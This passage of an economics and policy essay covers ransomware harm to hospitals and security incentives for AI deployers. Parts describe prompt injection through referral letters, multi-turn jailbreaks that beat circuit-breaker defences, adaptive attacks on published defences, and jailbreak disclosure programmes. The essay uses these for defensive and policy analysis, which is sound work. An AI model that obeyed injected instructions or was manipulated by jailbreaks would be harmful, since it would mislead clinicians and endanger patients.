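The most detailed account of how an attack on one hospital system affects neighbouring hospitals comes from San Diego. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit Scripps Health, whose four local hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff and colleagues examined two nearby emergency departments run by a different organisation. Daily visits rose from 218 to 251, and ambulance arrivals rose by 35%. The median wait for a treatment room went from 21 minutes to 31. The number of patients who left before anyone examined them more than doubled, from 158 to 360.

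The departments also confirmed 47 strokes during the attack, compared with 22 in the four weeks before it, but they scanned and treated these patients as quickly as usual. The study has no comparison group, and visits were still about 10% above their pre-attack level in the month after the attack, so some of the increase probably had another cause.

Patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital may have done much worse during the attack. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) studied the same two hospitals in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*. Of 10 such patients in the month before the attack, 4 survived with good brain function, compared with 1 of 22 during the attack and 5 of 12 in the following month. Longer ambulance journeys could explain this, but the researchers lacked full data on journey times and on whether bystanders had given CPR. With so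 few patients, a few with unusually poor chances of survival would change the results.

Neprash and colleagues studied many attacks and found no clear increase in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. The estimate for all hospitals in the same market was 0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.15. Both this and the San Diego result can be true. Scripps was an unusually large part of its local system, and minutes matter in cardiac arrest, so severe harm to a few patients could easily not show up in an average over all admitted patients.

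Abouk and Powell's *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) studied eight attacks that disrupted 15 Californian hospitals between 2014 and 2020. Emergency visits and admissions at these hospitals fell by about 8% in the first week and 16–17% in the second, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* (2024). Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by up to 7%, but their admissions did not change significantly. This suggests the San Diego figures are probably near the top of the range.

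*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) used the same attack database and found that the nearest hospital not under attack was 4 to 7 times further from rural hospitals than from urban ones, in both distance and travel time. Outpatient visits fell by 35% in the first week at rural hospitals and 22% at urban ones, but emergency visits fell by 10% at rural hospitals and 19% at urban ones. One plausible reason is that people kept coming to the attacked hospital because the alternative was too far away.

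These effects reach many more hospitals than are attacked. Between 2016 and 2021, 3.7% of general hospitals suffered a ransomware attack, but 23.5% of hospital markets had at least one hospital that was attacked (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023, *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*).

### How much of the loss the hospital pays

The main costs of a ransomware attack to a hospital are lost revenue and recovery. The draft of *Hacked to Pieces?* estimates that an average hospital, with annual revenue of $228 million, loses about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66%. Most hospitals have profit margins in the low single digits, so even this loss can be significant. If a hospital has a 2% margin and its costs stay the same, the lost revenue reduces its annual profit by a third.

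Recovery can take months, as it did for the small IT team in Indiana described in KFF Health News' *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*. Sophos, which sells security products, surveyed healthcare providers for its *State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025), and they put the average cost of recovery at $1.02 million, down from $2.57 million a year earlier. The median ransom payment was $150,000. Recovery and lost revenue together total roughly $2.5 million to $4 million, though the two may overlap.

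A few attacks cost far more. DHInsights, a trade publication, puts Scripps's loss at $122 million. That loss alone would add about $750,000 to the average across all 163 attacked hospitals.

The patients' losses are harder to put into dollars. The 42 to 67 deaths across 163 attacked hospitals average 0.26 to 0.41 per hospital. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, somewhat less than US regulators usually assume, they amount to $2.6 million to $4.1 million per hospital, about as much as the hospital's own loss. A lower value may be appropriate if many of these patients had little time left. But the count leaves out everyone outside traditional Medicare, every injury short of death, and any harm at neighbouring hospitals.

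Patients are also harmed when their records are stolen. Ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations exposed the information of 42 million patients over the same six years, or about 112,000 per attack. If each exposure does the patient just $10 worth of harm, in lost money or trouble, that adds another $1.1 million per attack. Fines and settlements can make the hospital pay for some of this harm. They are less effective at making it pay for a death, because it is very difficult to prove that a particular patient would have lived if the computers had been working.

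The hospital therefore probably bears about half of the total loss, and perhaps less. Outsiders bear a smaller share here than in the earlier worked example, where they lost three dollars for every dollar the hospital lost. If outsiders and the hospital lost equal amounts in that example, the socially optimal security spending would drop from $532,000 to about $347,000, which is still well above the hospital's private optimum of $216,000.

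However, much of the revenue that an attacked hospital loses goes to neighbouring hospitals that treat its patients. The hospital counts this as a loss when it decides how much to spend on security, but for society it is largely a transfer. The hospital therefore has a little more financial incentive to prevent an attack than its share of the real damage alone would give it.

The expected loss also depends on the probability of an attack. If 3.7% of hospitals suffered an attack over six years, the annual risk was about 0.6%. An average hospital that expected to lose $2.5 million to $4 million in an attack then had an expected loss of $15,000 to $25,000 a year, and including the deaths would roughly double it. This is the risk that remained after existing security spending, so that spending may still have been worthwhile. But a hospital that considered only its own ransomware losses had no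 reason to hire even one more security specialist.

That calculation may be much too low for today, because attacks more than doubled over those six years and security spending also prevents other kinds of breach. Estimates of the attack rate also vary widely. Tradeoffs (2023) cites an industry survey in which 6 in 10 healthcare companies reported a ransomware attack in the past year. Much of the gap must come from what each source counts, since a survey can include attacks that disrupted nothing. Even so, a hospital manager could use the two figures to justify very different budgets.

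### What hospitals do after an attack

*Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (2014) compared hospitals that bought security before a breach with those that did so in response to one. The study followed the spending and breaches of 2,386 US hospitals over five years, according to *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, a summary by Johnson, one of the researchers. Hospitals that invested proactively had fewer later failures and got more protection for their money.

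Good management could explain part of this better record, since a hospital that buys security early probably also trains its staff and updates its servers. The researchers also found that proactive investments did less good when they came from outside pressure than when hospitals made them voluntarily. That fits the idea that some hospitals buy what a rule requires and then make little use of it.

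Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tested this idea more directly with data on over 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They distinguish substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it adopts the practice mainly to look responsible. They compare symbolic adoption to putting an alarm company's sticker on the window without buying the alarm. Security spending reduced breaches only among substantive adopters, and the benefits took time to appear.

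The symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, and to belong to smaller hospital groups. But Angst and colleagues could not observe anyone's motives. They used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two classes according to how their risk of a breach changed over time, so one class's worse record is not very surprising. They interpreted the classes using theory and the hospitals' characteristics. A small hospital might also buy a monitoring system in good faith but have nobody to watch it, which would look the same in the data as buying it for show.

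More security can also harm patients. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes a study in which deaths among heart attack patients rose in the months and years after a hospital had a data breach. The researchers attributed this to the hospitals' subsequent security changes, not to the hackers. An extra login step may matter when a doctor needs a patient's record immediately. If this finding is right, the socially optimal level of security is lower than budgets alone would suggest, because security measures do some harm to patients.

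The largest recent test of how hospitals respond to ransomware came in February 2024, when an attack disabled Change Healthcare, a supplier that processes insurance claims for much of the US health system. Hospitals that had not been breached themselves suddenly had trouble getting paid. One might expect a disruption this widespread to raise security budgets everywhere.

The HIMSS figures, collected nine to ten months later, show no jump. The share of respondents who reported spending more than 10% of the IT budget on security fell from 21% in 2023 to 16%, but the sample is so small that a change of that size could be due to chance. Many hospitals had probably also set their 2024 budgets before the attack. Among respondents whose organisations had a specific security allocation, 55% expected it to grow in 2025 and 4% expected it to shrink.

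Security practices also changed little between 2023 and 2024, according to a benchmarking project that assessed 48 healthcare organisations in the first year and 54 in the second (HealthManagement, 2024). Hospitals may have needed more time to make changes. They may also have reasoned, correctly, that spending more on their own security would not have kept Change Healthcare running.

### Whether hospitals are simply short of money

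McGlave and colleagues found that attacked hospitals had higher average revenue than other hospitals ($361 million compared with $222 million) and were more likely to be profitable (77% compared with 70%). Only 26% of attacked hospitals were rural, compared with 49% of the others. The two groups had similarly advanced IT systems. Hospital managers often blame low security spending on their finances, but if that were the whole explanation, one might expect attackers to succeed most often at poor hospitals.

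This evidence is weaker than it looks, because criminals prefer victims who can pay. Poor hospitals might have much worse defences and still suffer fewer successful attacks if few criminals target them. The researchers could see only successful attacks, so they could not measure how often criminals tried or what share of attempts succeeded. But most of the hospitals that suffered attacks were making a profit, so an outright lack of money is a less convincing excuse for them.

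The timing of spending also weakens the argument that hospitals underinvest because they lack money. A hospital has less money after an attack than before it, so if it then pays for better security, it could probably have done so earlier. The attack probably changed its view of the risk or increased the pressure on its managers. Some hospitals may get help from an insurer or an emergency grant, but reactive spending is common enough for researchers to study it across thousands of hospitals.

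Staff shortages are a more plausible explanation. In the Sophos survey, 42% of healthcare organisations hit by ransomware said they had too few security experts watching their systems at the time. Almost as many, 41%, cited a security gap they already knew about. A hospital might leave a known gap open because it cannot afford to close it, because nobody has time, or because managers think the likely loss is too small to justify the expense.

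These explanations probably apply to different hospitals. A large, profitable city hospital can afford another security specialist, so the low expected loss and the harm that falls on others better explain why it doesn't hire one. A small rural hospital may care a great deal about its patients and still be unable to recruit anybody. Its patients also have the furthest to travel if its systems fail, so an attack may do the most harm where security is hardest to pay for. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and of safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. Existing research covers these hospitals least, and they are the ones for which a grant would be most likely to work better than a fine.

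## What deployers know about attacks on their AI

Deployers learn less from experience about attacks on their AI than about ransomware, because attacks on AI can be harder to notice. When ransomware hits a hospital, its computers stop working and the criminals ask for money. If the hospital's AI assistant follows an instruction hidden in a referral letter, the hospital may never find out.

Deployers can lack three kinds of information. A hospital, for example, may not know that people can attack its AI. It may know this but have no way to measure how well its system would resist. Or it may be unable to tell which of two products is more robust when it decides what to buy. A training course can teach staff about the threat, but measuring robustness requires better tests, and those won't help a buyer if the vendor withholds the results.

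### What practitioners knew before chatbots

The older studies mostly cover predictive models, such as those that classify images or forecast sales, and many of their respondents built models themselves. A hospital that buys a finished product probably knows less about attacks.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), researchers at Microsoft interviewed a machine learning developer and somebody responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, five of them in healthcare. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, which does not match its table.) Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of the attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was much more worried about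 phishing and malware, and thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

Many security staff assumed that companies such as Google had already tested their machine learning toolkits against attack. Ten of the organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. The sample leaned towards security-conscious sectors and organisations with mature machine learning projects, so the average organisation was probably less prepared.

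*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Fewer than three in ten reported any knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Respondents also reported which protective measures their organisations had, such as incident response plans. Organisations had more of these measures if somebody had already got around their AI, if they expected to become a target within a year, or if they had more experience of running AI. Company size made no significant difference.

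This looks like the reactive spending found in hospitals, which often budget for security after a breach. But the monitoring could also have come first, because an organisation that watches its systems closely is more likely to notice an attack.

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked why defences were so rare. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Almost none had tested a model against attack before releasing it, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards.

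The interviewees mostly learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which hardly ever included attacks on models. Clients and managers set many of these requirements, but they rarely knew about the attacks either. The main exception was a defence contractor who encountered such attacks regularly and had to persuade suppliers that the attacks were real. Other interviewees did not know whose job it was to defend the model, or could not find defences that were ready to use. Mink and colleagues wanted a varied sample rather than a representative one, so their study is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are.

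### What has changed since then

Awareness has improved. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% includes 40% that reviewed the tools periodically and 24% that checked them once. About a third of organisations had no process.

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still uses the older 37% figure to argue that organisations adopt AI faster than their security teams can evaluate it. The newer figure weakens this argument but does not refute it, since a hospital can have a process for assessing AI that doesn't include trying to attack it. The agenda ranks a shared library of reliable tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness. That would help deployers that want to defend their AI but don't know how,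 though the executives Gordon and colleagues surveyed expected little from information sharing.

Smaller organisations seem to be further behind. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's technology department, covers a representative sample of British businesses, most of them small. Only 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for managing its risks. Some of these businesses had not deployed AI yet, so the share among those that had is probably a little higher.

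Security experts don't necessarily know about attacks on language models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describes interviews with staff who monitor organisations for intrusions. The interviewers first asked what problems participants had noticed, then presented five risks specific to language models because they thought security experts might not have these in mind.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that a background in security was associated with greater concern about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning was not. This is weak evidence because they had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a 2023 conference, but it fits the larger survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which people who knew more about the attacks were more concerned about them.

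### What health organisations do

In the HIMSS survey from late 2024, half of respondents said their organisations permitted only approved AI tools, 30% said theirs allowed AI without formal restrictions, and 16% said theirs banned it.

| Does the organisation have | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approval process for AI | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Active monitoring of AI use | 31% | 52% | 17% |
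| A written policy on acceptable use of AI | 42% | 48% | 10% |

These figures probably overstate how many organisations look for attacks. A hospital that checks whether staff paste patient records into a public chatbot is monitoring AI use, but that check will not reveal a prompt injection. Respondents also chose their concerns about AI from a list, and the results include privacy, bias, deepfakes and patient safety, but no item for somebody manipulating the organisation's own AI.

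HIMSS also asked about incidents in which insiders had misused AI, through negligence or malice. Of the respondents, 11% reported such an incident and 24% did not know whether one had occurred. HIMSS thinks many organisations lacked the monitoring needed to detect them.

Several newer surveys suggest that hospitals have adopted AI faster than they have learned to supervise it. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) describes a survey of 233 US health systems by a financial managers' association and a market research firm. In the survey, 88% of the systems used AI internally, but only 17% had both a mature governance structure and a complete AI strategy.

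In late 2025, Censinet reported that 59% of health organisations required documented approval before introducing an AI system. That is higher than the 47% in the HIMSS survey, but the two samples differ, so there may have been no real increase. Censinet sells risk-management software to health organisations, so it benefits when they feel unprepared.

The most recent survey was also conducted for a security company, Imprivata. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the survey polled 250 health security and AI officials and found that 28% of health organisations had AI agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Of the officials, 72% said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata has an interest in alarming results because it sells a product that controls what AI agents in healthcare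 can access.

The 72% figure is the share of officials who reported unapproved deployments, not the share of hospital AI that is unapproved. A single doctor with an unapproved note-taking app could be enough for a "yes". Still, a security team cannot protect a system it does not know about, however much it has learned about prompt injection.

Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an AI meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians through an old recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. No attack was involved, but if an attacker had arranged for the summary to go to one outside address instead, the hospital might never have noticed.

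### Measuring robustness

A hospital that understands the threat will want to know how likely an attack on its own system is to succeed. A vendor may be able to give it a percentage, but that number depends heavily on who attacked the system and how many attempts they had.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compiled developer-reported success rates for prompt injection. These had fallen slightly over time, but attackers who could try ten times still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

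The kind of attack used can change the result even more. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts a model as it begins to generate harmful text. On a standard benchmark, attacks on models with this defence succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Other researchers then tried an automated attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation, and it succeeded about 54% of the time.

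Another defence in the review, which looks for statistically unusual text, catches about 90% of one type of machine-generated attack but cannot catch jailbreaks that people write by hand. The review also cites a test of 12 recent defences in which attackers adapted their methods to each defence and beat most of them, with success rates above 90%. A defence's published score may therefore be a very poor guide to how it will do against an attacker who has studied it.

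If a hospital tests its own system with 300 attacks and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. But if its testers were two people from the IT department with a list of old jailbreaks, the hospital would still know little about how well the system resists skilled attackers or new jailbreaks.

One engineer whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed accepted that no system would be immune to attack, but wanted to know a system's expected performance and the worst possible outcome of an attack. The worst outcome is often easier to work out. A hospital, for example, can list what its assistant has permission to do without knowing how often an attack would succeed.

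### Choosing between two chatbots

Buyers who cannot judge quality may end up with bad products even if they would pay for good ones. The economist George Akerlof explained why in a 1970 paper about used cars. The argument assumes that products differ in quality, that sellers know how good their own are, and that buyers cannot tell before they pay. It also assumes that good products cost more to supply and that buyers have no substitute for their own judgement, such as a warranty or a trusted inspector.

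Buyers will then pay only what an average product is worth to them. If that is less than it costs to supply a good product, the sellers of good products leave the market. Average quality falls, so buyers offer less, and more sellers may leave.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two clinical chatbots that answer nurses' questions about medicines equally well. The robust one costs its vendor $130,000 a year to supply and would be worth $150,000 to the hospital. The weak one costs $80,000 and would be worth $90,000. If the hospital could tell them apart, it would buy the robust one. That chatbot's vendor could charge $135,000 and leave the hospital $15,000 better off. The weak chatbot's vendor could not leave the hospital more than $10,000 better off without losing money.

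Now suppose the hospital cannot tell the two chatbots apart and thinks either is equally likely to be the robust one. A chatbot is then worth $120,000 to it on average, but the robust chatbot's vendor cannot afford to sell at that price. The hospital realises that any chatbot on sale for $120,000 must be the weak one, so it refuses to pay more than $90,000 and ends up with the weak chatbot.

A better product can sometimes stay on the market even when buyers cannot see its quality. With these invented numbers, the robust chatbot stays on the market if the hospital believes that at least two thirds of such products are robust, because the hospital then values a chatbot of unknown robustness at $130,000 or more.

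Some of Akerlof's premises fit AI products well. The products vary in robustness, as Gray Swan's contest showed, and making them robust costs money for testing and filters.

Sellers may not know how robust their products are. If vendors' engineers resemble those Mink and colleagues interviewed, many have never tested their own systems against attack. A vendor that doesn't know its chatbot is unusually robust will not think it underpriced and withdraw it, so the market will not unravel as Akerlof described. But the vendor has little reason to spend money on robustness that neither it nor its customers can see, so hospitals may still get weak products.

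Buyers can also get some information. A hospital can ask which model a chatbot uses and look up public test results for that model, but these results do not cover the vendor's filters or the hospital's own rules. Vendors don't always supply even basic documents. *AI Risk Alert* (Pennic, 2025) describes a Black Book Research survey of 182 US hospital leaders, in which 41% named missing vendor documentation as a barrier to auditing their AI. This was the most common supplier-related barrier. However, these documents describe how a model works and performs, and might not reveal much about its resistance to attack.

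Many buyers rely on reputation. In the DSIT survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when buying software because they bought from established companies. Only 22% considered security to a large extent, although 69% of large businesses did. A company's reputation reflects the security of its products only if customers hear about successful attacks, which they rarely do.

Certification could also help. Mink and colleagues found no certificate in machine learning security that clients could require engineers to hold. One of their interviewees had taken other security courses only to satisfy big clients, so suppliers respond when customers know what to ask for.

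A short trial might even lead the hospital to favour the weak chatbot. Nurses will notice in the first week if the robust one wrongly refuses their questions, but they will not find out that the weak one is easy to manipulate unless somebody manipulates it.

Better information would not change the purchase if patients bore most of the harm and robustness was worth only an extra $20,000 to the hospital. The robust chatbot would be worth $110,000 to the hospital but cost $130,000 to supply, so the hospital would knowingly buy the weak one.

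### Why successful attacks rarely become known

Someone who jailbreaks a hospital's chatbot has got what they wanted, so they have no reason to complain. A consultant who reads a summary corrupted by prompt injection will probably assume the AI made an ordinary mistake. Practitioners also have difficulty telling attacks from ordinary errors. Two people surveyed by Grosse and colleagues described image-recognition errors that had sent autonomous vehicles along dangerous paths, and both doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

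Organisations that notice an attack often don't report it to anyone else. DSIT found that only 40% of British businesses that had identified a cyber breach or attack of any kind had reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. US healthcare organisations have to report breaches of patient data, but somebody who tricks a chatbot into giving bad advice may not expose any data.

Outside researchers find many jailbreaks but have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and get permission before publishing anything. Anthropic's rules apply even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model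 has the same weakness.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and points users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

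Developers may also have legal reasons to ignore reports. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help prove that the company was negligent. Developers also grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, and a high grade makes their product look bad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for reform, so they have chosen examples that support it, but the restrictions they quote come from the companies' own rules.

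Some secrecy is justified because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Conventional software security deals with this by keeping a flaw secret for a limited time. Since 1988 the coordination centre CERT/CC has received reports of flaws, worked with the affected companies on fixes, and published advisories afterwards. As Kumar and colleagues explain, each flaw also gets a severity score and an identification number in a public database. A hospital can look up the flaws in its software, but it has no equivalent record of the jailbreaks that affect its chatbot.

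Parts of such a system now exist for AI. Anthropic lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other developers. Anthropic has also published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, although it depends on developers choosing to engage.

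Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports, alert every affected developer and relevant government body, and publish statistics for each model. The statistics would help hospitals choose between two chatbots by showing how often people had jailbroken each model and how quickly its developer had fixed it, though hospitals would not be among the first to hear about a new jailbreak.

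### Whether few known attacks mean little risk

The simplest explanation for the small number of known attacks is that few have happened. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 people said that somebody had got around their organisation's AI, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Most of the others described data breaches or ordinary hacking, or gave too little detail to classify.

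About half of the respondents also thought an attack in the coming year was unlikely. Many gave sensible reasons for dismissing particular attacks, such as that no outsider could reach their data or that nobody would gain anything. One respondent's data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, so a stranger would find it hard to tamper with.

Even the attacks that organisations notice mostly cost them little. In the DSIT survey, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at zero, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. Attacks on AI may be similar, with many minor nuisances and a few disasters. A disaster would also be hard to hide. If people were manipulating hospital AI on a large scale to steal money or hurt patients, somebody would probably have noticed.

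However, a lack of reports is only reassuring if somebody would have detected and reported any attacks. Suppose a hospital discovers an attack only if it monitors its AI, and the public hears about it only if the hospital reports it. Using the 31% from HIMSS and the 40% from DSIT, about one attack in eight would become public, so five known attacks would imply about 40 in total. These rates come from different countries and different questions, and monitoring must miss some attacks. If only one attack in 100 became public, five known attacks would imply 500.

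The reassuring surveys are also old. Grosse and colleagues collected their answers before hospitals had agents that could change a booking or send an email, and an attacker has much more to gain from attacking such an agent than from attacking an image classifier.

Researchers could find out which explanation is right by measuring how often hospitals notice attacks. With a hospital's permission, they could put harmless instructions, such as a request to mention a car park, into test referral letters and count how often staff reported something strange. If staff caught most of them, the lack of reported attacks would be good evidence that real ones are rare, but it would be almost no evidence if they caught only one in 50.

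They could also search the stored conversations and documents of randomly chosen hospitals for attempted attacks, including hospitals that have never reported one. This would work only at hospitals that keep such records, and those hospitals may be better defended than average.

Researchers could avoid that problem by using decoys. They could set up a chatbot for a fictional clinic and an agent that appears to control the clinic's appointments and prescriptions, then count the attempts to manipulate each. If attackers ignored both for a year, spending little on defending AI would look sensible. If they attacked only the agent, a small budget might still be right for a hospital whose AI just answers questions, but the 28% of health organisations that already have agents in production would have more reason to worry.

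## How responsibility is divided between developers, vendors and deployers

When a hospital deploys AI, the developer, the vendor and the hospital can each do part of the work of defending it, and each may hope that another will do it. Even if the hospital knew exactly how often people attacked its AI, it would still have to decide how much of the defence to leave to the others.

Economists distinguish two reasons for underinvesting in defence. Free riding means benefiting from somebody else's effort without contributing. A hospital free rides if it skips its own filter because the developer has already trained the model to resist attacks. Moral hazard means taking less care because somebody else will bear the loss. A developer's contracts create moral hazard if they leave the hospital to pay when a jailbreak succeeds.

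A hospital that free-rides on a developer's defences still suffers from attacks, so it would start spending on defence if the developer stopped. A developer that bears none of the loss has a moral hazard problem and would not start spending even if the hospital stopped. Moving more of the loss onto the developer would correct this, but free riding can continue even when every party bears its own losses.

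### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The harm from free riding depends on how the parties' efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) illustrates three cases with the walls of a city. In the total effort case, safety depends on the strength of a single wall that everyone builds together. In the weakest link case, it depends on the lowest point of the wall. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and safety depends only on the highest one.

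In Varian's model, each party compares the cost of its effort with what it would lose if the system failed. The hospital in the earlier example expects to lose $1 million from attacks on its assistant and can halve the risk with its first $100,000. Suppose the vendor expects to lose $400,000 in future business, and a dollar reduces the risk equally whoever spends it. If each were defending the system alone, the hospital would spend $216,000 and the vendor $100,000.

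In the total effort case, the party that gains most per dollar does all the spending. Once the hospital has spent its $216,000, spending another dollar is not worth it to the vendor, so the vendor contributes nothing.

This can leave the work to the party that is less effective at it. Suppose each dollar the vendor spends on defence reduces the risk as much as two dollars spent by the hospital. The hospital still does all the work, because it has much more to lose and so gains more from each dollar it spends. If the vendor did the work instead and took both parties' losses into account, it would spend about $215,000 and cut the probability of a successful attack to 19% of its original value, whereas the hospital spends almost the same amount and cuts it only to 32%.

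Protection can be worse when the vendor and the hospital decide in turn. Suppose each dollar the vendor spends buys as much protection as three of the hospital's. If both had to choose at the same time, the vendor would spend about $82,000 and the hospital nothing. But the vendor finishes its product before the hospital installs it, and it knows that the hospital will spend $216,000 to make up for missing protection. The vendor therefore spends nothing, and the hospital gets slightly less protection at more than two and a half times the price. Varian proves that in the total effort case, deciding in turn never produces more security than deciding simultaneously, and sometimes produces less.

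When security depends on the weakest link, nobody gains from being more careful than the least careful party. If a dollar again buys each party the same amount of security, the hospital and the vendor each spend $100,000, because that is all the vendor is willing to spend. They might settle on less, since neither has a reason to spend if it expects the other to spend nothing. Adding parties with different costs tends to make a weakest-link system less secure, because one of them may find security very expensive, but it tends to make a system that depends on total effort more secure, because one of them may find security cheap.

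Varian treats the best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the party that gains most doing everything. That is one possible outcome, but not the only one. Suppose the vendor has built a $100,000 defence that halves the risk, and the hospital cannot add to it but can replace it with a stronger one. Spending $216,000 on a replacement would reduce the hospital's expected loss by only a further $184,000, so it leaves the weaker defence in place.

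### When one hospital's neglect discourages another

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied situations in which a party does less because others also do less, unlike free riders, who do less because they can rely on others' efforts. They began with airline security, where an airline that checks its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to an unchecked bag transferred from another airline. Its own checks are therefore worth less to it if the other airline has none.

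Two hospitals that share a database of patient records could face the same problem. Suppose each has a 20% chance of losing the data through its own systems and a 20% chance of losing it through the other's. A loss costs each hospital $1 million, and losing the data twice is no worse than losing it once. Either hospital can prevent losses through its own systems for $180,000.

If the other hospital has protected itself, protection saves $200,000 and is worth buying. If it has not, there is a 20% chance that the data will be lost anyway, so protection saves only $160,000 and is not worth buying. Either both hospitals protect themselves or neither does. This is Kunreuther and Heal's main result for identical parties, and it holds for a wide range of costs and risks. They also found that the incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. With ten unprotected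 partners, protection would save the hospital only about $21,000.

The example depends on damage that can happen only once. If ten injected instructions each corrupt a different summary, the harms are separate, and a hospital that blocks one instruction gets the full benefit whatever its partners do. The result therefore applies better to a stolen database than to a series of small errors.

### Jailbreaks and shared records

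Defending a hospital chatbot against jailbreaks is closest to the total effort case. An attacker has to get past the developer's training, the vendor's filter and the hospital's own restrictions, so work on any of them helps. If each dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk, regardless of who spends it, protection depends only on total spending. But as Vassilev and colleagues warned, a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. The more the defences share weaknesses, the closer the situation is to the best shot case, in which protection depends on the strongest defence and a second filter adds little.

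One party can do most of the work of defending an AI system while the others free ride. For general jailbreaks, that party should probably be the developer, because a single fix to the model protects every hospital that uses it. The developer can do little to defend a hospital's own rules, such as a ban on ranking its surgeons, because it does not know those rules.

When several organisations can write to a shared record, the least careful one determines how easily an attacker can plant a prompt injection in it. Suppose twenty clinics can add letters to a regional record that a hospital's AI assistant reads. An attacker needs only one clinic that is careless about who can edit its letter templates, however careful the other nineteen are. The hospital's safety does not depend entirely on that clinic, because the hospital can filter what its assistant reads and limit what the assistant can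 do. But for keeping malicious text out of the record, spending money on the least careful clinic will do more good than spending the same amount on the most careful one.

### A model in which a weak rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety for one party or for both. Their model has a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist that adapts the model to one field. The specialist could be a healthcare vendor or a hospital that builds directly on the model. They act in this order:

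1. The regulator announces minimum safety levels.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to split future revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to a safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level β₁.

Revenue rises with final safety, and each party's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the two split revenue equally and the other constants are 1, their profits are

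Developer: β₁/2 − β₀²

Specialist: β₁/2 − (β₁ − β₀)²

Either can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

Without regulation, the specialist raises the product's safety level by 0.25, whatever level it starts from, because any further increase would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer makes the same calculation and also contributes 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

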